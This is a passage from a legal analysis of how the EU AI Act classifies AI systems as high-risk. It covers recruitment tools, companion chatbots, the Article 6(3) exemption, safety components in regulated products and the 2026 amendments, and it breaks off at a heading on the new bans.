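Now suppose the company publishes a sales page in which a manager uploads fifty CVs and asks the assistant for the best five. The terms of service still exclude recruitment, but under paragraph 12 that exclusion no longer keeps the assistant out of the high-risk category, because the company's own example promotes a listed use. The classification covers the whole assistant, including for customers who only draft emails with it.

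The company could instead sell a separate recruitment product and meet the high-risk duties for that product alone. The Commission accepts this separation only if the general assistant operates independently and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose.

The case is harder if the block still works and the advertisement is wrong. Article 3(12) includes promotional materials, and in its discussion of elections the Commission treats advertising a system for a purpose as evidence of intention, whatever the system's actual effect. By the same logic, the assistant is probably high-risk even though it refuses the advertised task. The company can avoid this result, which may seem harsh, by withdrawing the page. A more lenient rule would let providers attract recruiters with a promise and then point to a weak block when an authority objected.

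The advertisement might instead show the assistant scheduling interviews, or writing a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already defined. The Commission gives both as examples of tasks that can qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption. If an independent reseller advertises the assistant for ranking applicants, the advertisement is not information from the original provider, and the reseller may itself become the provider under Article 25.

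### A companion chatbot with crisis safeguards

Suppose a companion chatbot, which offers conversation and emotional support, recognises messages about suicide and shows the user a helpline number. Companionship is not a listed use, and the European Commission confirms in its draft that language-based companions are not specifically high-risk. The safeguard does not affect this classification, so a companion chatbot without one would be in the same tier, although its users would presumably be in more danger.

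A safeguard that listens for distress in the user's voice could move a companion into the high-risk tier. Annex III includes emotion recognition, which means inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as their voice or facial expressions. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include call-centre software that detects anger in customers' voices and a smartwatch that monitors the wearer's mood and suggests improvements. A companion with this safeguard would probably fall within the entry too, but one that analysed only the words of typed messages would probably not, because the Commission does not treat the content of text as biometric data. A provider might therefore choose text analysis to avoid the high-risk duties, even if voice analysis would identify some users in crisis earlier.

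Suppose the provider then starts selling the same chatbot as therapy. Annex III has no entry for therapy, but the chatbot may become high-risk through the route for regulated products. Under the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/745), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease, but not if it is intended for general well-being. The same chatbot, with identical code, would probably fall within that law if advertised as a treatment for depression, but would normally stay outside it if advertised as a companion.

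As a medical device, the chatbot is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act only if its risk class under medical-device law requires an independent body to assess it. Manufacturers can certify most devices in the lowest class themselves. If the chatbot's class requires independent assessment, the provider cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption, which is available only for Annex III systems.

The provider might add a notice that the chatbot does not give medical advice, next to testimonials from users who say it cured their depression. Under paragraph 12, this notice would carry little weight, because the draft's general principles cover both routes into the high-risk tier. Medical-device law still determines whether the product is a medical device.

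### When the customer becomes the provider

If an AI company genuinely excludes its assistant from use in recruitment and a customer uses it for that anyway, the customer may have changed the system's purpose and so taken on the provider's duties. If so, the original company is no longer the provider of that specific system under the amended rule in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, gives the example of a company that connects a general-purpose chatbot to its own recruiting tool. The tool sends the chatbot CVs with a prepared prompt and receives a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though nobody has altered the underlying model, and must then carry out the risk management, documentation and conformity assessment.

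A customer that turns a chatbot into a high-risk system needs information about the chatbot to meet its legal duties. Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, requires the original company to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. None of this applies if the original company has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A written exclusion can therefore keep the chatbot out of the high-risk tier and relieve its maker of the duty to help customers who ignore the exclusion. An employer that ignores it could be legally responsible for bias in the model without having a right under Article 25(2) to examine it.

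Article 25(4) might fill part of this gap. It requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and assistance they will provide, and it has no matching exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk use. Schnurr considers it unclear whether a company exempt under paragraph 2 still has duties under paragraph 4. He also asks whether technical safeguards must back up a written restriction before the paragraph 2 exception applies. The words "clearly specified" suggest that a written restriction is enough, but the European Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25 that may address this.

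If the AI company instead advertised its assistant for ranking applicants, an employer that uses it that way has not changed the system's purpose. The employer therefore remains a deployer, and the AI company has the provider duties, including testing the system for bias.

Many customers will not make such a deliberate choice. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees. Personnel staff still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this changes the assistant's purpose, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Microsoft and Apple, which have an interest in the answer, but the uncertainty is real.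 Comparing candidates is close to the evaluation that the Commission places within the recruitment entry.

A lawyer in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it. In the article's hypothetical example, Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a customer company does so anyway. Article 25 does not specify when an employee's unauthorised act counts as the employer's change of purpose. An employer that had prohibited the practice would have a better defence than one whose managers encouraged it. An effective technical block would also protect the customer by stopping employees from accidentally putting Copilot to a high-risk use.

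The rule is least suited to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Suppose a manager asks an agent to clear a shared inbox, and the agent sorts the job applications in it into promising and weak ones. Schnurr argues that Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour, because nobody has decided to use the system for hiring. Prohibiting this use in the terms of service would do little, since the manager never chose it. A technical limit that stopped the agent from evaluating applicants would still protect them.

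## The exemption for systems with little influence on decisions

Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk tier even though their intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The exemption depends on whether the individual system plays a minor role in decisions about people, so strong safeguards do not help a system qualify. For example, excellent bias testing does not make a hiring tool eligible, but a crude program that files CVs into folders may be exempt.

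Under the text of the rule in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The next subparagraph applies this exemption to any system that meets at least one of four conditions, and the last subparagraph excludes every system that profiles people. The 2026 amendments left all three subparagraphs unchanged.

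### The four conditions

Each condition concerns the task the provider intends the system to perform. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give examples of systems that can qualify and explain what would disqualify them.

| Condition | A system that can qualify | A change that would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | It scores the applications or labels some as more useful |
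| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flags errors or contradictions in finished work | It proposes a substantially different result |
| (c) Detecting decision-making patterns, or deviations from them | Compares completed benefit decisions with earlier ones for quality control | It proposes outcomes in live cases |
| (d) Preparatory task for an assessment | Gives a benefits official the relevant law and internal guidelines | It recommends a decision in the case |

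Narrow procedural tasks (condition (a)) and preparatory tasks (condition (d)) overlap, but preparatory tasks come before the assessment, while narrow procedural tasks can also take place during it. The Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

Under condition (b), an improvement must not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the person affected. The Commission points out that the legislature wrote "improve", not "review". A safeguard that rereads rejected applications and recommends reversing an unfair rejection would fall outside condition (b) because it changes the outcome, even though it would help the applicant.

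Condition (c) allows a system a more substantial role and is the only one that mentions a safeguard, "proper human review". A person must complete the assessment first. The system may then compare it with earlier decisions and explain any discrepancy, but it may not propose a new assessment based on criteria it has inferred from past cases. The Commission expects the review that follows to be meaningful and comprehensive, covering both the system's output and the evidence behind the original assessment. The applicant-ranking tool cannot meet this condition, however thorough the recruiter's sign-off is, because the tool assesses the applicants before the recruiter does.

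### Material influence on a decision

Under Recital 53, a system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of the decision. The European Commission uses this test to interpret the four conditions. For preparatory tasks, the Commission considers the task's role in the process and how close it comes to the final human decision. General background information can be preparatory, but a recommendation or evaluation in the particular case cannot.

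A small difference in what a system does can determine whether it is exempt. Software that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's own list of qualifications is exempt, but it is high-risk if it works out the qualifications itself from a brief description of the job, because they can strongly influence who is hired.

In recruitment, a system counts as evaluating candidates if it "appreciably influences" the process, for example by drawing up a shortlist, even if it does not decide who gets the job. Software that checks whether an applicant is a member of the bar can be exempt, as long as it only reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and passes problems to staff. Software that condenses an applicant's background into a low, medium or high risk rating is high-risk.

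A lawyer could lose the job because of a wrong "not confirmed" just as they could because of a bad risk rating. The Commission's distinction therefore depends more on whether the system evaluates the person than on how serious the consequences are. This makes the test easier to apply before a product goes on sale, when nobody has data on its consequences, but it also makes the test only a rough measure of risk.

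### What human involvement can show

Providers often present human review as the main safeguard in systems of this kind. Paragraphs 70 and 71 of the European Commission's draft limit how much human review can affect a system's classification. Under paragraph 70, human involvement does not affect whether a system falls within Annex III, because it cannot change the system's purpose or area of use.

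Under paragraph 71, the type and degree of human involvement can help to show under Article 6(3) that a system's task is narrow and procedural, is preparatory, or only improves work that a person has completed. But the provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

Software that ranks job applicants cannot qualify for the exemption, even if a recruiter studies every CV before approving the ranking. Doubling the time spent on each CV might protect applicants better, but the software would still rank them. Software that only corrects the grammar of a recruiter's written assessments can qualify if the recruiter assessed every applicant alone, because the software then contributes nothing to the substance of the decision.

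A practical reason for this strictness is that a provider can easily write a review step into its instructions, and an authority cannot tell from the instructions how carefully recruiters will carry it out. The draft's example of background checks includes formal human review, but the Commission finds that the software's output heavily influences which candidates advance. The disadvantage is that a provider that designs a demanding review and can show that it works gets the same classification as one that only adds a button for recruiters to click.

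### Profiling

Even a system that meets one of the four conditions is high-risk if it profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. The European Commission explains that profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour.

AI systems always process data automatically, so whether they profile people usually depends on whether they evaluate a person or merely handle information about one. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling if the system draws no conclusions about them. Customs software that rates a shipment's risk from its route and contents does not profile people either, because it evaluates goods.

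The exclusion can apply even to a system meant as a safeguard. In one of the Commission's examples, software looks for deviations from a company's usual hiring decisions before recruitment is complete, and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It might otherwise qualify for the exemption under condition (c), but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. In another example, a system uses anonymised data to audit past hiring decisions for bias. It is exempt because it evaluates no identifiable person and plays no part in current recruitment.

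A company that wants to check its hiring for bias therefore has a reason to use anonymised data and wait until the decisions are final. That protects recruiters' privacy, but the check comes too late to help the applicants in that round unless the company reopens their cases.

### The applicant-ranking tool and a file sorter

The applicant-ranking tool meets none of the four conditions. Scoring and ranking are more than a narrow procedural task. No one has completed an assessment that the tool could improve or compare with earlier decisions. The task is not preparatory either, because a score for each applicant is a specific evaluation. The tool also profiles applicants, since it uses their personal data to predict how well they would do the job. Profiling alone would rule out the exemption.

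The European Commission gives an example of almost the same product, which generates rankings such as a "top 5" that recruiters may review and override. The Commission classifies it as high-risk because the scores serve as a primary input to the decision. Neither the provider's bias testing nor the recruiter's sign-off would change this analysis.

If the provider removes the scores and sells a version that only sorts files, that version should be exempt. It converts CVs into a common format, detects duplicates and puts each CV in a folder for the vacancy that the applicant chose. The Commission considers a system exempt if it organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search. The draft cites condition (d) for this example but calls the task procedural, which is condition (a). The two conditions overlap, so a provider could reasonably cite both.

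The search function can be hard to classify, because the draft also describes a high-risk tool that searches CV databases for criteria such as years of experience and produces a shortlist. A search that returns every CV containing the word "accountant" looks like ordinary file handling, but if the software lists the best matches first, it is ranking applicants. A plain keyword search with several criteria falls between these two cases, and the draft gives no example of one.

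The sorter is exempt regardless of how reliably it works. Suppose it handles 2 million applications a year and misfiles 1 in 1,000, so that recruiters never see 2,000 of them. The sorter would still be exempt, whereas the ranking tool in the earlier worked example, which had a 99% bias check and treated 20 applicants unfairly, remains high-risk.

The comparison makes the rule look somewhat worse than it is. Random misfiling is a different wrong from discrimination, a company can probably detect missing files more easily than biased scores, and many of the lost applications would have failed anyway. Still, the example shows that a system with a minor role in decisions is not necessarily low-risk. The Commission accepts that "certain risks might remain" in an exempt system.

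### Systems made of several modules

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk tier by splitting the ranking tool into modules that extract information from CVs, compare it with the job description and rank the applicants. The first module would look procedural on its own, but paragraphs 75 and 90 of the European Commission's draft treat linked modules as one system, so the exemption does not cover it. The same applies to AI agents that work together through linked actions.

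The law firm Freshfields calls what remains of the exemption a "limited carve-out" for components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Interview scheduling is a plausible example, since the Commission considers a scheduler exempt if it only matches calendars, sends reminders and arranges any accessibility support that candidates ask for. A company could sell such a scheduler alongside its candidate-ranking tool. But if the scheduler offered interviews only to candidates with high scores, it would be acting on the ranking, and the company would struggle to present the two as separate.

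The CV sorter can change tier in the same way. It is exempt as a filing program, but if the provider configures it to prepare CVs for the ranking tool, it becomes part of a high-risk system without any change to its code. If a customer connects the two tools, Article 25's rules on changing a system's purpose may make the customer the provider of the combined system.

Judging linked modules together is sensible because their combined result affects applicants. It also prevents a provider from treating a safeguard as a separate, harmless product. A bias filter between the ranking module and the recruiter changes the ranking, so it is part of the system that evaluates applicants.

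### Whether low risk alone is enough

All this assumes that a system must meet one of the four conditions. The opening words of Article 6(3) could also be read to let a provider show, without meeting any of them, that its system poses no significant risk even though it evaluates people. Gasiola and colleagues come close to this reading when they treat Article 6(3) as the point where low probability of harm enters the classification. If the reading is right, bias testing and human review could bring the ranking tool's risk below the threshold. The tool's profiling would still rule out the exemption, so systems that do not profile anyone would benefit most.

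Paragraph 88 of the European Commission's draft treats the list of conditions as exhaustive and rejects a separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk. Meeting one condition is enough for the exemption, as long as the provider interprets that condition in light of the material-influence test.

The wording partly supports the risk-based reading. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, "including by" not materially influencing decisions, and "including" normally introduces one possibility among several. Recital 53 contains a second possibility, that a system does "not harm those interests substantially". Under the same recital, systems without material influence "could include" those that meet the conditions, which sounds more like examples than a closed list.

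The second subparagraph of Article 6(3) lists only four conditions under which the exemption applies. Although it does not contain the word "only", the list would have little purpose if a provider could ignore it. Recitals help to interpret an article but cannot add a fifth condition to it.

Article 6(6) is stronger evidence for the Commission's reading. It allows the Commission to add or modify conditions for the exemption if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that some systems within Annex III pose no significant risk. The legislature therefore expected that some low-risk systems might fall outside the four conditions, and left it to the Commission to exempt them. This power would be largely redundant if each provider could already exempt its own product by showing that it posed no significant risk.

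The Commission's reading is therefore more persuasive, although its draft still gives risk some role in the analysis. In the passage on recruitment, the Commission tells providers considering the exemption to examine a system's potential impact on candidates' careers and the risk of discrimination. This can be reconciled with paragraph 88 if the risk meant is the risk that comes with the task, not the risk that remains after the provider takes precautions.

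Providers that adopt the other reading would be taking a risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines, and Article 80 requires those authorities to use them, together with the conditions in Article 6(3), when they review a provider's claim to the exemption.

Article 6(6) leaves one legal route for safeguards to count towards the exemption. The Commission could add a condition for systems with, for example, independently tested protections, if it had evidence that such systems pose no significant risk. Article 6(8) forbids any change that lowers the overall level of protection, and the amended Act lets Parliament or the Council block the change within three months. The Commission can use this power to change only the list of conditions, so systems that profile people, such as one that ranks job applicants, would still not qualify.

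### How the legislature arrived at the four conditions

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act contained no exemption, so it classed every system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. That rule would have been simple to apply, but it would have put the file sorter in the same tier as the ranking tool.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed an exemption in its position of December 2022. A listed system would not be classed as high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. Like the final rule, the exemption depended mainly on the system's role.

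Parliament's position of June 2023 came closer to testing actual risk. A listed system would have been high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. Whether a risk was significant depended on the severity, intensity, probability and duration of its effects and on whom it could affect. Since probability counted, a provider could have argued that its safeguards made harm unlikely enough to keep the system below the threshold. A provider that took this view of its system would have had to notify a national authority, which would then have had three months to object.

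More than a hundred civil society organisations opposed an exemption of this kind in September 2023. They argued that it would let developers decide whether the main duties applied to them, and asked for a return to the Commission's original approach. The following month, Parliament's lawyers criticised a draft list of exemption conditions from the negotiations, partly because it would create legal uncertainty. Their objection differed from the civil society groups', since a list of tasks can be a poor guide to risk even if every developer applies it honestly.

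The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act became law in 2024. The opening of Article 6(3) keeps Parliament's phrase "significant risk of harm", while the emphasis on material influence resembles the Council's approach. The four conditions narrowed providers' discretion, and the exclusion of profiling narrowed it further. The final text dropped the advance notification Parliament had proposed and instead requires providers to document their assessment and register the system.

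An undated earlier wording, in a copy of the article on a website of the search company Algolia, introduced the list by stating that this "shall be the case" if a system fulfilled at least one criterion, which made it clearer that meeting one criterion was enough to show the absence of significant risk. The earlier wording did not rule out other ways of showing this, and the final wording does not expressly do so either, so both readings remain possible. But the move from Parliament's general threshold to a list of tasks fits the Commission's interpretation better, because a full assessment of each system's risk would have made the list unnecessary.

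### Documentation, registration and review

A provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. Under Article 6(4), it must document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and give the assessment to an authority on request. The European Commission expects the document to cover four points:

- the system's intended purpose
- why the system falls within Annex III
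- which condition applies, and why
- why the system does not profile anyone

The list does not include an estimate of harm or a description of safeguards. A provider of the file sorter could complete the document without knowing how often the program loses an application.

The provider must also register the system in the EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty in the 2026 amendments, but the final regulation kept it, describing registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The regulation instead removed two items from the entry, a short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk and a list of the member states where the system is available. The entry still names the condition the provider relies on.

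This saves the provider little work, because it must still write down its reasons for the authorities, and the public loses more than the provider gains. The Commission encourages companies that buy an exempt system to check the database, but an employer considering the file sorter will learn only that its provider relies on condition (a) or (d), not why. A job applicant has no right under Article 6(4) to see the full assessment.

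If a provider successfully relies on the exemption, the high-risk duties no longer apply to the provider or to deployers. Because the exemption lifts these duties, providers may be tempted to engage in risk hacking, which they can do here simply by describing the system's task as smaller than it is. For example, the documentation might describe a feature that ranks applications as "organising" them.

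Article 80 is the main protection against wrongly claimed exemptions. If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempt system is high-risk, it must evaluate the classification. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance and take corrective action by a deadline. If the provider does not act, the authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn. Authorities may also use the database for their own checks, although the shorter entries will give them less information.

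A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk rules faces a fine under Article 99. The maximum for breaching a provider's main duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the EU's amending regulation extended this to slightly larger firms known as small mid-caps. If a provider made an honest mistake, the authority first orders it to comply, so a fine for the misclassification itself requires evidence that the provider meant to avoid the rules. Sales material that promises a shortlist would be good evidence if the provider had registered the system as only handling files.

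The penalty for failing to document or register an exempt system depends on which authority supervises it. Article 99(4), which sets the €15 million maximum, does not list these duties, so national law determines the penalties that national authorities can impose. The amending regulation gives the AI Office broader powers over the systems it supervises, including fines up to the same maximum for breaches of provisions that Article 99(4) does not list. An AI laboratory that sold a file sorter built on its own model could therefore face a larger fine for failing to register it than a recruitment company with the same product.

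## Safety components in regulated products

Article 6(1) classifies AI in regulated products, such as lifts, toys and gas boilers, as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require an independent conformity assessment. Under this rule, a safeguard can itself be the high-risk system. The design of the rest of the product can also affect whether the AI is high-risk, which is rarely the case under Annex III, the other route to high-risk classification.

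### Two ways to become a safety component

Article 3(14), as amended in July 2026, defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A part fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such dangers.

The first test depends on the purpose that the provider specifies, much as under Annex III. The provider has less control over the second. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the evidence for it comes from the system's architecture and the ways the system could fail. Failures include missed detections, false alarms, slow responses and performance that drifts over time. A purely theoretical possibility of failure does not meet this test, and neither does a failure that causes only inconvenience or financial loss.

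| AI system in the draft | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that measures gas concentrations and orders a shutdown | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent harm |
| Lift controller that times the doors for efficiency | Yes | A malfunction could injure a passenger |
| Farm system that targets chemical spraying to use less | Yes | It could spray people nearby |
| Thermostat that learns a household's routine | Usually not | Failure normally means discomfort or a higher bill |
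| Music recommender in a connected toy | No | It protects nobody, and its failure endangers nobody |

Whether a thermostat counts as a safety component can depend on the product's design and its likely users. The Commission says the same of smart door locks and child locks on appliances, particularly where children or other vulnerable people are concerned.

### When the safeguard is the high-risk system

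In one of the European Commission's examples, an AI vision system monitors the area where an industrial robot works and slows or stops the robot when it detects a person. The system is a safety component because its provider intends it to prevent injury. An AI system that supervises another safety device also has a safety function, so a manufacturer that adds a second AI system to check the first has two safety components to classify.

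Workers may step within the robot's reach because they trust the camera, and a missed detection could then kill someone. This risk is a reason for the rule, even though the rule seems to penalise the more sophisticated protection. A manufacturer that instead protected workers with a fence and a switch on the gate would have no AI system to classify.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, illustrate this argument with an imagined forklift accident. An AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind boxes, and the driver has to brake by hand. Nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, because the forklift kept no record. The high-risk duties on testing and logging address this kind of failure, but they also give manufacturers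 some reason to prefer a simpler safeguard even where AI would detect people more reliably.

Adding a protective function to an existing AI system can also move it into a higher risk category. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contrasts AI that optimises industrial energy consumption, which may not be a safety component if its failure only wastes energy, with AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown. A manufacturer that added this shutdown function to its energy optimiser would make the optimiser a safety component.

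Article 6(1) does not make an ordinary chatbot's output filter high-risk. The filter might count as a safety component, because the definition covers parts of AI systems as well as parts of products. But Article 6(1) would make it high-risk only as part of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, and an ordinary chatbot is not such a product.

### The gas appliance

The European Commission illustrates the failure test with an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The system's purpose is to save energy, which is not a safety function, but it is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that an AI failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or explosion. An AI system that only adjusts the heating schedule to the household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result of its failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

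The manufacturer can therefore keep the AI out of the high-risk tier by limiting what the AI controls. If the AI can choose when the boiler runs but cannot change the mix of gas and air, its errors cannot cause bad combustion.

Suppose instead that the AI still controls combustion, but the manufacturer adds a mechanical cut-off that closes the gas valve whenever conditions become dangerous. Neither the Act nor the draft settles whether the AI is still a safety component, so any answer is an inference.

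Several passages suggest that the cut-off should count. The Commission's gas example depends on how the product is designed, and under paragraph 39 of the draft, the question is whether a failure endangers anyone "in the product context". Paragraph 40 lists blocking a protective response as one way AI can endanger people, which implies that protective responses elsewhere in the product are relevant. Article 6(1b) of the amended Act also refers to systems whose failure "would endanger" health and safety, and if the cut-off works, a failure of the AI would only turn off the heating.

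The Act's definition of a safety component refers to the component's failure but leaves open whether to assume that the rest of the product works. The Commission counts lane assistance in a car as a safety component because it might unexpectedly steer the car into a collision, even though an alert driver could sometimes correct it.

Gas law provides a further objection to always counting other protections when deciding whether an AI system is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2016/426* (2016) requires manufacturers to design gas appliances so that the failure of a "safety, controlling or regulating device" does not lead to an unsafe situation. An AI system that controls combustion is plausibly a controlling device, which *Appliances burning gaseous fuels*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the law, lists separately from safety devices. If other protections always counted, the AI in a lawful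 gas appliance would hardly ever be a safety component, and the Commission's example would apply mainly to appliances that already break gas law.

The first reading is still somewhat more convincing, because the draft focuses on the whole product and its hazards. On that reading, the cut-off would have to cover every danger the AI could cause. A switch that reacts only to overheating would not be enough, because a badly adjusted burner can produce carbon monoxide at normal temperatures. The cut-off would also have to work independently of the AI, as with the recruiter and the bias check, and the AI must not be able to override it. The international standard for medical-device software expressly takes into account protection outside the software, but the AI Act has no such provision.

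The robot's vision system is a safety component because of its purpose, so even a perfect cut-off would not change its classification. To avoid that classification, the manufacturer would have to give the protective job to something else, such as the fence, and use the camera only for a task like counting parts. The camera's failure must also not endanger anyone.

### Independent assessment and harmonised standards

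The second condition in Article 6(1) concerns the product as a whole. EU product laws draw on a common set of assessment procedures, called modules A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. Most of the others involve a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority to assess products. Each product law determines which modules are available, with stricter ones for riskier or more complex products.

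If a law always lets the manufacturer use module A, the second condition is not met, so the AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1), even if its failure could hurt someone. The European Commission notes that radio equipment law lets manufacturers assess the safety of wireless devices themselves, even if they do not follow standards. A smart thermostat could therefore be a safety component under the first condition and still stay outside the high-risk tier.

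Other laws, including those on toys and machinery, allow module A for certain products only if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise a notified body must be involved. For example, a ride-on toy car might have an AI system that stops it before it hits anything. If the manufacturer follows the standards and does its own assessment, it could argue that the law does not "require" an independent assessment of that car, so the AI system is not high-risk.

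The Commission rejects this argument in paragraphs 56 to 58 of the draft. The deciding factor is the stricter scrutiny that the law requires for the product, and the Commission regards compulsory use of harmonised standards as equivalent to assessment by a notified body. The manufacturer may choose how to show that its product complies, but this choice does not determine the product's tier.

Recital 15 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), the new Toy Safety Regulation, supports paragraph 59. According to the recital, the manufacturer's choice of procedure "should not affect the classification as a high-risk AI system". This is strong evidence for toys, although the regulation becomes fully applicable only on 1 August 2030, as Product Compliance Institute's *New EU Toy Safety Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 published* (2025) reports. It is weaker evidence for other products,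 because a recital in a toy law cannot determine what the AI Act means for all of them.

Article 43(3) of the amended AI Act gives better support for the view that AI stays in the high-risk tier when the manufacturer chooses self-assessment. It lets the manufacturer of a product containing high-risk AI choose self-assessment where product law offers it, but only if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission has adopted, covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This condition would have little purpose if choosing self-assessment took the AI out of the high-risk tier.

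Following standards thus makes the manufacturer's assessment easier but does not change the risk tier. Recital 20 of the European Union's amending regulation confirms that including a high-risk AI system does not by itself require a notified body to assess the product. For now, the option of avoiding a notified body by following standards is mostly theoretical, because the only AI Act standard published by October 2026 covers quality management, not the requirements for high-risk systems. If the remaining standards are not ready by August 2028 and the Commission has not adopted common specifications, the toy car's manufacturer will need a notified body.

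### What the 2026 amendments changed

Recital 7 of the EU's amending regulation says the old definition of a safety component was unclear and risked placing too many systems in the high-risk tier. The amended definition keeps both tests and now also explains what a safety function is. The recital also says that AI does not have a safety function merely because it operates inside a regulated product.

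Under the new paragraph 1a of Article 6, AI is not a safety component if it serves only purposes unrelated to safety, such as helping users, automating tasks, checking quality, or making a product perform better or a service more efficient or convenient. Paragraph 1b, also new, makes an exception for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. The gas appliance's combustion controller therefore remains a safety component, because its failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning, fire or an explosion.

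Paragraph 1b does not mention property, although the definition in Article 3(14) does. An AI system might save energy in an unattended pressure vessel, where its failure could ruin the equipment but could not hurt anyone. The system meets the failure test in the definition, but paragraph 1a seems to exclude it and paragraph 1b does not reverse that exclusion. The more specific rule probably prevails, so the system would not be a safety component. A manufacturer could not be sure, however, because an optimiser that can destroy property is arguably not limited to "non-safety related aspects".

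Under paragraph 1c, the second condition is not met if product law requires an independent assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference. This should keep many wireless household devices out of the high-risk tier.

The European Commission's draft of May 2026 is still mostly consistent with the amended Act. It quotes the old definition, but its explanation of a safety function is almost identical to the new one, and it already treats optimisers as safety components only when their failure is dangerous. Its treatment of property needs correcting, because it counts property throughout the failure test. It also deals with radio interference under the meaning of "safety component", whereas the amended Act puts that exclusion in the second condition.

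Another amendment, the new Article 2(13), requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that limit particular AI Act duties where certain product laws protect people at least as well. A provision like the gas law's rule on device failure might qualify. The AI would stay in the high-risk tier but with fewer duties. Because the relief would depend on what the law requires of all manufacturers, a manufacturer that voluntarily added a better cut-off would get no further relief.

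### Machinery

The amendments affect the robot's vision system most, because they moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act still classifies AI in Section B products under Article 6(1), but most of its high-risk duties do not apply directly to that AI. The vision system can therefore still be high-risk if machinery law requires an independent assessment, but its manufacturer's duties will come from the Machinery Regulation. The Commission's May draft predates the move, so its readers could easily miss this.

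The Commission must add the new duties to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. These duties must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, logging and human oversight, and its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The list leaves out Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties. A factory that runs the robot will still have to follow workplace safety law, but the amending regulation does not guarantee that the factory will have equivalent AI-specific duties.

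Ståhl and Romani object that the move leaves AI safeguards in machinery without specific rules until 2028. Under the amended timetable, however, the AI Act's duties for regulated products would not have applied before 2 August 2028 either, so the move itself creates a gap only if the delegated acts are late or incomplete. General safety rules for machines also continue to apply. The new Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks.

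Ståhl and Romani's concern about the content of the future rules is harder to answer. Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own AI standards, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot supply a protection missing from the law. EUROGIP likewise expects the effect to depend on what the delegated acts contain. A company designing a robot's vision system today can be fairly confident that the system is a safety component, but the company does not yet know exactly which AI requirements the system will have to meet.

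## Bans that depend on whether safeguards are adequate

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) of the Act have banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans always cover systems made for these purposes. Whether they cover a general image generator can depend on whether its provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, so weak safeguards can make the whole product illegal to sell. No other part of the Act makes a system's legal category depend so directly on safeguards.

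### From the Grok case to the bans

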